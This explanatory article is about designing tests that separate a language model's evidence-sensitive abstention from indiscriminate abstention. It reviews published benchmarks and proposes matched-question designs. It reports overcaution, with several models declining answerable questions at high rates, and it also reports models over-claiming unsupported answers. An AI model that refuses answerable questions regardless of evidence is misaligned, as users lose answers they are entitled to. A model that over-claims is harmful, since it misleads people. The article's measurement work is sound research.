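# Testing whether a language model abstains because the evidence is insufficient

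## Abstention, over-claiming and the four outcomes of a test

People ask language models questions about documents, images and data that sometimes do not contain the answer. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer or verdict. It may respond that it cannot tell, choose an "insufficient evidence" option if there is one, or ask for what is missing. A model over-claims when it gives a definite answer or verdict that the available evidence does not support.

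Because over-claiming misleads people, a model that abstains often can look careful. It may be careful, or it may abstain about equally often whether or not the evidence is sufficient. This indiscriminate abstention produces the same replies as careful abstention when the evidence is insufficient, so a test has to be designed to tell the two apart. The design starts with a definition of sufficient evidence.

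### Sufficient and insufficient evidence

Suppose a neighbour gives the police this statement about a broken shop window: "I was walking the dog past the bakery when I heard glass break. A man in a red jacket ran off towards the station. That was Tuesday 4 March, my daughter's birthday." An officer wants to know what date the window broke. The statement is sufficient evidence because a competent reader could answer the question from it. Without the last sentence, the statement fits more than one date, so the evidence is insufficient. The right response changes from "4 March" to "I cannot tell from this statement". Two versions of a question that differ only in whether the evidence is sufficient form a matched pair.

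Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question, not on the model. The shortened statement is still good evidence about the colour of the jacket, and the full statement contains the date even if a weak model misreads it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly distinguishes the kind of question a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) contains from the reason a particular model cannot answer it.

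In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) analysed the judgements of 83 people on whether mathematical and common-sense questions had a definite answer. The participants did well above chance on both kinds, though they recognised the answerable questions more reliably. The reasoning models in the study, all fairly small, abstained less accurately than the people, but the people had an easier task because they chose between two labels while the models had to write a free response.

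### The four outcomes

Crossing the state of the evidence with the model's response gives four outcomes.

| | Model abstains | Model gives a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence insufficient | Hit | Over-claim |
| Evidence sufficient | False alarm | Answer, right or wrong |

"Hit" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, which studies how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. Here the signal is a gap in the evidence, and the model reports it by abstaining. The hit rate is the share of insufficient-evidence questions on which the model abstains, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sufficient-evidence questions. If a model reads 100 statements without the date and abstains on 80, its hit rate is 80% and it has over-claimed on the other 20. If it also abstains on 10 of 100 complete statements, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

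A model can give a definite but wrong answer even when the evidence is sufficient. For example, it may misread "4 March" as "14 March", which is a different error from inventing a date when the evidence gives none. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) counts both errors as "false positives". This makes it easy to calculate how many of a model's definite answers are right, but it hides which kind of error the model makes.

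The labels also vary between papers. Madhusudhan and colleagues call a correct abstention a "true negative". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "true abstention" and uses "false commitment" for an answer to an unanswerable question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hit as acting when action is warranted.

Psychologists have long measured over-claiming in people with questionnaires that mix real and invented items. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* describes one that asks how familiar people are with 36 biblical characters and events. The list includes Cain and Abel, but also "The Journey of Aruk", which is not in the Bible. Someone who claims to know everything gets full marks on the real items, so only the invented ones reveal the over-claiming. Conversely, questions that do have answers reveal when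 a model always abstains.

### Three policies that ignore the evidence

A model could ignore the evidence when deciding whether to abstain. It could always answer, always abstain, or abstain at random on a fixed share of questions, say 70%.

| Policy | Hit rate (also the score on a test of unanswerable questions only) | False-alarm rate | Best possible score on a half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|
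| Always answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always abstain | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Abstain at random on 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The half-and-half test gives a point for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient and for answering correctly when it is sufficient. The last column shows the score if every answer to a sufficient-evidence question is right. The random policy gets 35 points out of 100 from its abstentions (70% of 50) and 15 from its answers (30% of 50). It can't score above 50, however often it abstains.

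On a test made only of unanswerable questions, by contrast, always abstaining earns a perfect score, and the random policy can get any score, depending on how often it is set to abstain. Such a test ranks models only by how often they abstain, because abstaining is never a mistake. Tests without unanswerable questions have the opposite fault. Common benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, so on a multiple-choice test a random guess always has a better expected score than "I don't know".

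### VisionTrap

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a one-sided score can mislead. The researchers collected 300 images of things that do not exist and wrote five questions about each. One image shows a mechanical horse, and one question asks what it consumes to keep its machinery running. Nothing establishes the answer, so the right response is to abstain. The prompt listed some uncertain answers, such as "The answer is unknown", and asked the model to return the number 5 if its own answer was like these. The researchers then tried 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2.0, an older image dataset.

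LLaVA 7B, a small open model that accepts images as well as text, abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate of the four models compared, but also on 97.2% of the answerable ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate on the unanswerable questions, 60%, but abstained on only 15% of the answerable ones. Ranking the models by their abstention rate on unanswerable questions alone therefore put LLaVA above Gemini, even though LLaVA abstained about equally often on both kinds of question and Gemini abstained four times as often on the unanswerable ones.

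LLaVA's abstentions also depended much more on the layout of the question than on its content. When Saadat and colleagues switched to a format with four answer options, none of them correct, its abstention rate on the unanswerable questions fell to between 0% and 4%, depending on the type of image, and it mostly picked the first option.

These models are older, so the figures are no guide to current systems. Part of Gemini's 45-point gap may be a reaction to strange pictures, because the unanswerable questions are mostly paired with surreal or fictional pictures and the answerable ones with ordinary photographs. This hardly matters for LLaVA, which abstained on 97% of plain questions about ordinary photographs, a failure on any comparison. The scoring may also have been harsh in places. The researchers counted some responses as answers even though they came with the justification that the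 question made no sense, which many readers would accept as abstention.

### Discrimination, criterion and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model's abstentions separate insufficient from sufficient evidence. LLaVA had no discrimination on VisionTrap's questions. Criterion is how readily a model abstains, whatever its discrimination. Two doctors may read X-rays equally well, yet one orders a second scan at the slightest doubt and the other only when the picture is nearly unreadable. They differ in criterion, so the number of second scans each orders doesn't measure how well they read X-rays. Signal detection theory estimates discrimination with d' and criterion with c.

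Dong and colleagues studied a related decision, whether a model should call an outside tool such as a search function. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were given equal weight. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, whereas Phi called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it. The remedy for one model would therefore have made the other worse.

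A sentence in the prompt can make a model much more likely to abstain. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, told a later version of LLaVA to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Its abstentions on unanswerable image questions rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but its correct answers to answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed that drop and made the instruction look much more successful than it was.

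Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, about 70 of them are correct. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For example, in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster who gives 95% before every wet day and 85% before every dry one is badly calibrated, but those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

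*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) reports that models can show the same split. It examines how well a model discriminates between its own right and wrong answers, whereas an abstention test examines how well it discriminates between sufficient and insufficient evidence. These distinctions don't always match, because a model may be rightly unsure of its answer to a hard problem that contains everything needed to solve it.

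### Refusing a harmful request

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, however much information it has on the subject. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use "abstention" for both kinds of declining and group the reasons for it into three categories: the query, which may be vague or lack context; the model's knowledge; and human values, such as safety and privacy. This usage suits a survey but is too broad for a test of how models respond to weak evidence. Hasanov and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both treat safety refusal as a different behaviour with a different cause.

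The same four outcomes apply to safety tests, with unsafe requests in place of insufficient evidence. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a hit is refusing an unsafe request and a false alarm is refusing a safe one. Doing well on such a safety test is not evidence that a model will do well on questions with missing dates.

Confusing refusal with abstention can also spoil a test. If the witness had described a poisoning in detail, a model might refuse both versions of the question because of the subject, and the scorer would record a hit and a false alarm. Using harmless subject matter largely avoids this problem.

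### How tests came to include both kinds of question

Early reading tests for machines had the opposite imbalance to VisionTrap's main set. Most of their questions had answers, and the unanswerable ones were mostly there through noise, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about short passages. Paid writers made each new question relevant to its passage and checked that the passage contained a tempting wrong answer. A system that always abstained scored 48.9 out of 100 on the final test, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions had no answer. The best system of the time scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. The researchers also inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had answers.

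The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 lack an answer only because the passage doesn't contain one, and another paragraph could supply it. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead collected questions that are unanswerable by nature, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 of these and 2,337 answerable questions chosen because they are similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) objects that a model can recognise the unanswerable questions by their type, since a question of taste or philosophy is easy to spot. The objection is fair, and including answerable questions does not remove it if they are visibly different in type.

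Abstain-QA, a dataset by Madhusudhan and colleagues, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, half answerable and half not, and includes a table of outcomes similar to the one above. On its exam-style questions, with a prompt that warned of the consequences of wrong answers, Mistral 7B abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4 Turbo on 39%. The overall abstention rates imply that Mistral also abstained on about 57% of the answerable questions, and GPT-4 Turbo on about 3%. Both models are now old, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has some reason to abstain on an answerable exam question. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo was much better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, although it abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones.

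*AbstentionBench* (2025) also includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, but researchers do not always use both. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) count mistaken "I don't know" replies to answerable questions on their own test. For SelfAware, they report only how often models decline the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

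## Why a difference within one model says more than an average abstention rate

The table below lists, from weakest to strongest, five claims a tester can make after counting a model's abstentions. Next to each claim is a rival explanation, which would make the claim true even if the model couldn't recognise insufficient evidence. Each claim after the first rules out the rival explanation in the row above.

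| Claim | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The model abstains often | The questions or the prompt would make almost any model abstain |
| It abstains more than other models | It is more cautious than they are, whatever the evidence |
| It abstains more when the evidence is insufficient | Those questions differ in some other way, such as topic or strangeness |
| It does so on the same questions, with only the evidence changed | It responds to a cue peculiar to this kind of question |
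| It also does so on new kinds of question | The new kinds happen to share the cue |

### Claims about how often a model abstains

A high abstention rate may come from the test itself. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a set of 100 questions that all call for abstention. GPT-4o abstained on none of them with an ordinary prompt and on all 100 with an instruction about abstaining. A model that always abstains would also have abstained on all 100.

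Giving several models the same questions and prompt deals with that problem, but models also differ in caution. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) hold back from tasks they shouldn't do. Anthropic's models had a roughly neutral criterion, Google's models leaned towards acting, and models with openly available weights fell in between. Discrimination didn't follow this pattern and varied among models from the same developer. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, discrimination (d') hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, but the criterion (c) rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more reluctant to abstain. Anyone who looked only at its abstention rate might have concluded that it had become worse at recognising when to stop.

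Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions about long passages. Every question had "none of these" as an option, and two in every five had the right answer deleted. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of these" on 62% of the questions whose right answer was missing and 27% of those whose right answer was still there, a difference of 35 points. The larger Qwen3-32B chose it on 48% and 11%, a difference of 37 points. The two models are almost tied on this difference, although the small model looks clearly better if only the questions with missing answers are counted.

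### What a comparison within one model removes

The shift is a model's abstention rate on questions with insufficient evidence minus its rate on questions with sufficient evidence. Suppose a model opens many of its replies with a disclaimer that the scorer counts as abstaining, and this adds 20 percentage points to both rates. The subtraction removes those points. It also removes the effect of general caution and any effect of the prompt that is equal on both kinds of question. Comparing the abstention rates of two models doesn't remove these effects, because they can differ between the models.

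The effects that cancel can be much larger than the effect a tester is looking for. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how an earlier turn in the conversation stated a claim, without changing the evidence. With neutral evidence, an insisting user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 points, and a confident statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's by 32. Part of the 41 points may come from the scoring, because the insisting user asked the model to confirm a claim and the scorer counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention. Either way, a tester who used the insisting wording only for the questions with insufficient evidence would have found a large shift unrelated to the evidence. Using the same wording for both sets of questions would have cancelled most of that shift.

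The difference between the two abstention rates is less informative when a model abstains so often that it has little room to abstain more. A model that abstains on 98% of questions with sufficient evidence can abstain at most two percentage points more often on questions with insufficient evidence. A tester should therefore always report both rates along with the difference.

### PhantomBench

A shift between two different sets of questions supports the third claim in the table, but the sets may differ in more than their evidence. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those with no match in a text collection of over two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They asked models whether each thing existed, what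 it meant, and when and where it arose. They counted a reply as an over-claim if it gave information about the thing as if it were real.

Among the six models that answered the full set, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 93% of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B on about 91%, and Gemma 3 12B on about 27%. Jung and Gonen also asked a smaller group of questions about common, real concepts. Many models abstained much more on the invented concepts than on the real ones, so their abstention was selective. However, the three models that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than other models on real ones. Jung and Gonen infer that part of these three models' success came from a general tendency to abstain.

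That inference is reasonable, though the comparison may slightly underrate these models. The questions come from templates, and a template such as "When did X originate?" doesn't have a clear answer for every real concept. When models abstained on common concepts, their replies often treated the concept as real but stated that it had no particular date or place, and some of those replies were probably correct.

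A more serious difficulty is that invented concepts are also unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept. Rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with rates on rare real concepts (0.76) and much more weakly with rates on common ones (0.32). A model that abstains on whatever it has seldom seen would produce this pattern even if it couldn't tell real things from invented ones. Jung and Gonen find the similarity useful because it means that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in research. But it is a confound for a tester who wants to know whether a model recognises that something doesn't exist, and the remedy is to compare invented concepts with rare real ones.

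### ArcticAbstain

Keeping the question the same removes differences in topic and familiarity. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with a benchmark called ArcticAbstain. One language model extracted one finding from each of a set of Arctic research papers, and a second model wrote a question that the finding would answer. Automated checks then confirmed that the paper supported the right answer and contradicted each wrong one.

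Each of the 194 questions has two versions. The first offers the right answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct response. Nothing else changes except the order of the options, which is random. Eight models answered each version three times at a high reasoning setting, producing 9,312 responses. They had no access to the papers or a search tool, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

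| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer missing | Shift (points) | Adjusted p | Right when it answered, right answer present (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 | 0.0011 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 | 0.0008 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 | 0.187 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 | 0.187 | 59% |
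| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 | 0.198 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 | 0.331 | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 | 0.198 | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 | 0.198 | 52% |

When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing it raised them by only 5.05 points on average. The abstention rate therefore depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained slightly more often than Claude Fable 5.1 when the right answer was missing (51% against 47%), but removing the answer changed Sonnet's rate less than a quarter as much as Fable's.

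Wilcox and colleagues tested each model's shift for statistical significance. If removing the right answer made no difference to a model, each question's change in abstention would be equally likely to go in either direction. They therefore flipped the signs of these changes at random many times and counted how often the average was as large as the real one. This happened less than 5% of the time for five of the eight models. But eight tests at that threshold have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one spurious result, if the tests are independent. The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several tests, and only the shifts of Astra and Fable 5.1 remained significant.

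The other six models may still have responded a little. All eight shifts were upward, and a test of 194 questions can easily miss a real shift of two or three points. Errors in the questions could also have hidden part of the effect. No Arctic scientist checked them, and if an option marked wrong is actually right, a model that chooses it has not made a mistake.

### When the model can't answer an answerable question

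ArcticAbstain counts every abstention as a false alarm when the correct answer is among the options. But a model that was not trained on an obscure finding about Arctic sediment is right to abstain from a question about it, even when the correct answer is listed. A 63% false-alarm rate could therefore come from a model that abstains indiscriminately or from one that abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

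The last column of the table helps to decide between these two possibilities. It combines the abstention rates with an overall score that Wilcox and colleagues report, which is the share of all responses that were correct, counting abstentions as correct when the right answer was missing. Astra scored 54.1%. Half the responses came from the version without a right answer, where Astra abstained 74.1% of the time, and this accounts for about 37 of the 54 points. The other 17 points must come from right answers to the other version, so Astra answered about 34% of those questions correctly. It attempted only 37% of them, so it was right on roughly 92% of those it attempted. The same calculation gives about 58% for Sol, which attempted nearly everything. These figures are approximate because the abstention rates pool the three trials, whereas the overall scores are medians across them.

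Astra was right on 92% of the questions it chose to answer, and there are two possible explanations. It might know the answers to about 92% of all the questions and abstain on an arbitrary selection of them. Or it might know about as much as Sol and abstain mostly on questions it doesn't know the answers to, in which case it would get about 38% of the declined questions right if it had to answer them. The second explanation is much more likely, since no other model was right on more than about 70% of the questions it attempted.

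Astra responded far less to the removal of the answer. For every 100 questions, it answered 37 when the right option was there, about 34 of them correctly. When the right option was missing, it should have answered none, but it answered 26. If these were mostly questions it also answered when the right option was there, it picked a wrong option on about two-thirds of the questions it had got right in that version. Whether Astra abstained was related far more closely to whether it knew the answer than to whether the right option was there.

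Lack of knowledge also limits how large a shift can be. If a model doesn't know the finding, the options in both versions of the question are unfamiliar to it, so it should abstain on both. The largest shift a sensible model can show is therefore the share of questions it knows. Sol's 58% is what a model would score if it knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, so its shift could have been around 43 points. Its actual shift was 1.9 points, so ignorance explains only part of Sol's failure.

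### What a test distinguishes from what

"Does the model know when to abstain?" can therefore mean several things. ArcticAbstain tests whether a model can distinguish lists that contain the right answer from lists that don't. PhantomBench tests whether it can distinguish invented concepts from real ones. A factual quiz in which every question has an answer can only test whether it can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so testers have to report which distinction they measured.

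When testing whether a model abstains because evidence is insufficient, it helps to give the model the evidence. Eltahir and colleagues did this with questions about passages, selecting ones that other models couldn't reliably answer without the passage. On these questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "none of these" 90% of the time when the right answer was missing and 18% of the time when it was present. The difference was 72 points, compared with 3.9 points for the same model on ArcticAbstain.

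The two tests differ in other ways. Eltahir and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and "none of these" is a more obvious choice than "I abstain from answering" when a list has no right answer. Such wording can matter a good deal. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answers from mathematics questions and found that Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked an option on about 31% of the questions it could normally solve. When they told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct, the figure fell to 9%. An effect of that size would explain only about a third of the gap between 3.9 and 72 points. Much of the rest probably comes from the passage, which lets a model check each option instead of remembering an answer.

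The contrast also shows why the last claim in the table needs its own evidence. A tester who had seen only the passage questions would have expected Gemini to notice missing answers almost anywhere.

### The forced-answer control

A forced-answer control is a separate run in which the model must answer every question. It shows which questions the model could have answered, so the tester can tell an unnecessary abstention from a sensible one. Wilcox and colleagues did not run one, which is why Astra's 92% can be read in two ways. Claude Sonnet 5's results are even harder to interpret. It abstained on nearly half the questions that had a right answer and got only about 59% of the rest right, no better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which abstained on 6%. Either Sonnet 5 could answer fewer of the questions than Gemini, or its abstentions had little to do with which questions it could answer.

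Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran the control on GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and got 637 right. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 566, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers, 337 of its 566 abstentions (about 60%) were on questions it had first answered correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

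GPT-4o's confidence in the first run predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. But the model was very cautious. It abstained about half the time even when its confidence, adjusted to match its actual accuracy, was 77%. A tester could not learn any of this from the 56.6% abstention rate alone, and without the forced run might have concluded that GPT-4o knew the answers to fewer than half the questions.

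A forced answer can be a lucky guess, so the tester has to allow for chance. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic problems that contained enough information to solve them. Three models abstained on about a third of the problems. When the researchers removed the option and asked the models those problems again, they got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from bias rather than inability. But guessing alone would give 50%, and a model that could solve about a third of the problems it had abstained on and guessed the rest would score about 66%. On that calculation, about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary and the others were on problems the models couldn't solve.

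To reduce the role of luck, Kim and Jung did the forced run three times and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then removed the right answer from these questions and allowed the model to abstain. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 81% of them, while GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, abstained on only 55% and picked a wrong option on the rest. Not knowing the answer can't explain these errors, because GPT-4.1 nano had solved the same problems three times. Since each model has its own set of solved questions, the figures are better for judging one model than for ranking several.

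Kim and Jung's design still leaves out one run. They never allowed the models to abstain while the right answer was present, so the study has no false-alarm rate. A complete test of a question therefore needs three runs:

- the version with sufficient evidence, with abstaining forbidden
- the same version, with abstaining allowed
- the version with insufficient evidence, with abstaining allowed.

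The forced run identifies the questions the model can answer. On those questions, the shift in abstention between the other two runs measures how well the model responds to the evidence. The tester should report the remaining questions separately, because abstaining on them when the evidence is sufficient may be good judgement about the model's own limits and so shouldn't count as a plain error.

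### When the average rate is the right figure

Average rates are still useful. Suppose a company runs a helpline and pays compensation each time its model gives a customer false information. The total it pays depends on how often this happens, regardless of the reason.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A company that pays for each error should clearly prefer the newer model, which gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. But this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from caution. Similarly, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each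 described 38.8% of things accurately, but Llama abstained more and described 30% falsely, compared with 59% for Gemma.

A buyer also needs answers, and in *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half the questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines the two concerns in an index for people choosing between models. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts an abstention as zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that a model that abstained on everything would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Scores are now much higher, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard with 54, so a model that never answered would be far behind.

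An average abstention rate is only a good guide if the test has the same mix of questions as customers ask. Take a model that abstains on 80% of questions with insufficient evidence and 10% of those with sufficient evidence. If one customer question in ten has insufficient evidence, the model will abstain on 17% of all questions and over-claim on 2%. If half do, it will abstain on 45% and over-claim on 10%. A company needs both rates to make this calculation and to redo it when its customers' questions change, so the overall abstention rate from someone else's test isn't enough.

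## Building matched questions with sufficient and insufficient evidence

A complete test has three runs, each using a version of a question with either sufficient or insufficient evidence. Most of the work in building a pair of versions is changing one fact and checking that nothing else changed.

### From one question to three versions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question together with evidence that settles it.
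2. Find a fact that the answer depends on.
3. Remove, replace or contradict that fact, and leave everything else alone.
4. Confirm that more than one answer is now possible.
5. Make a control version, which keeps the fact but loses an irrelevant one of equal length.

Take a notice about an invented ferry and the question "When does the morning ferry reach Orrane?"

| Version | Evidence | Right response |
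|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The morning ferry to Orrane leaves Tessick at 9:40. The crossing takes 35 minutes. The café seats 24 people. Dogs travel free. | 10:15 |
| Insufficient | The morning ferry to Orrane leaves Tessick at 9:40. The café seats 24 people. Dogs travel free. | "I cannot tell" |
| Control | The morning ferry to Orrane leaves Tessick at 9:40. The crossing takes 35 minutes. Dogs travel free. | 10:15 |

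The ferry's arrival time depends on its departure time and the length of the crossing, and the insufficient version leaves out the length of the crossing. The ferry could then arrive at 10:00 or at 11:00. It is easy to overlook another detail that still determines the answer. If the notice also said that the boat starts back at 10:20 after five minutes at the pier, a reader could work out that it arrives at 10:15 without knowing how long the crossing takes, and a model that abstained would be making a mistake. Deleting some facts also leaves the conclusion unchanged, so the question's author has to check the effect of every deletion.

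Deleting a sentence shortens the notice and may make it read oddly, which might make a model abstain more, so the control version tests for this effect. Like the insufficient version, it loses five words, one of them a number, but it keeps the crossing time. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of full notices and 60% of insufficient ones. If it abstains on 12% of the controls, it is responding to the loss of the crossing time. If it abstains on 55% of them, it is responding mostly to the deletion, and only 5 points of the 50-point increase depend on which fact is missing.

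A second question about the same notice makes the design stronger. For "How many people can sit in the café?", the sentence about the café is essential and the sentence about the crossing is irrelevant, so each shortened notice is sufficient for one question and insufficient for the other. A model has to compare the notice with the question, because neither alone determines the right response.

The equal-length control is a proposal and not yet established practice. The closest published comparison deletes one piece of evidence at random.

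### Essential and redundant evidence

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) made that comparison with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples (16 on average) in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver uses them to translate new phrases. The examples contain everything the solver needs, so deleting one may make some of the questions unanswerable.

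To find the essential examples, the researchers gave each example a Question Damage Score. A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer, and an example's score is the number of questions that need a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so deleting that example damages both. In a puzzle about Abawiri, the third example means "the child's earth". The solver can do without it, because the first example ("the bird's earth") and the second ("the child's car") together contain both words and the same possessive construction. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential to some question.

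The researchers then made two reduced versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example. They told three models to use only the examples and to mark any question they couldn't answer from them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 11 puzzles it had originally answered when the highest-scoring example was removed, and on 10 when a random example was removed. The 11 abstentions alone therefore don't show that the model was responding to missing evidence.

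This control is imperfect because a random deletion sometimes removes an essential example too. The counts also include puzzles for which the model produced no output. Another reason to doubt that Claude was responding to the evidence is that it had abstained on 13 of the original puzzles but, the published counts imply, answered 9 of them after the targeted deletion, when it had less evidence. Random variation between runs probably explains much of the switching between answering and abstaining, so a tester should run each version several times. The other two models hardly responded to either deletion. Gemini 3 Flash newly abstained on two puzzles after the targeted deletion and GPT-5.4 on none, and neither newly abstained on any puzzle after the random deletion.

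The puzzles also show why each question should be scored separately. If a deletion damages two questions out of ten, the other eight are still answerable, so a model could handle the damaged questions badly and its accuracy on the whole puzzle would fall by at most 20 percentage points.

### Deleting, swapping and contradicting

Deletion is only one way to make evidence insufficient. Other changes require the model to attend to the evidence in different ways, as the ferry notice illustrates.

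| Change | In the ferry notice | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the fact | Remove "The crossing takes 35 minutes" | The crossing time is absent |
| Replace it with a near miss | "The crossing costs 35 crowns" | The sentence gives a price, not a time |
| Swap the whole text for a random one | A recipe for soup | The text is about something else |
| Contradict the fact | Add "The crossing takes 50 minutes" | There are two crossing times and no way to choose |
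| Remove a tool | An agent can no longer open the timetable | It has no means of finding the time |

The near miss has the same number of words as the sentence it replaces and keeps the number 35, so it needs no separate control for length. The contradiction makes the notice longer, so an irrelevant sentence should be added to its control.

Replacing the passage with a random one is the easiest change to make but reveals the least about the model's judgement. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) compared this with removing the passage. On the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with the right passage, 40% with no passage and 100% with a random one. With no passage, it may have relied on what it remembered from training, whereas an irrelevant passage was an obvious sign that something was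 wrong. Neither result shows whether the model would notice if a single fact were missing.

The results were different on BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions. None of the six models abstained when given a random passage, and they tended to answer "no" instead. A "no" may mean that the passage doesn't support the claim or that the claim is false, and a tester can't be sure which. Questions with many possible answers avoid this problem.

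A passage that lacks the answer is much harder to reject when it is on the right topic. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and replaced the passage that answered each one with ten others from the same law book. They then asked four open-weight models to answer from those passages alone. The models correctly abstained 95.0% of the time when the passages were random. The researchers also tested four search methods that picked passages resembling the question, and the figure fell to between 73.8% and 76.8% for three of them. The fourth, an older method called GloVe, mostly returned off-topic passages, and the models abstained 90.0% of the time.

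A model can reject a random passage just because it is about the wrong subject. A near miss has the right subject and much of the right vocabulary, so the model has to check whether the passage contains the fact needed to answer the question. When a search tool gives a language model passages that lack the answer, they are mostly near misses, because search tools return passages that resemble the query.

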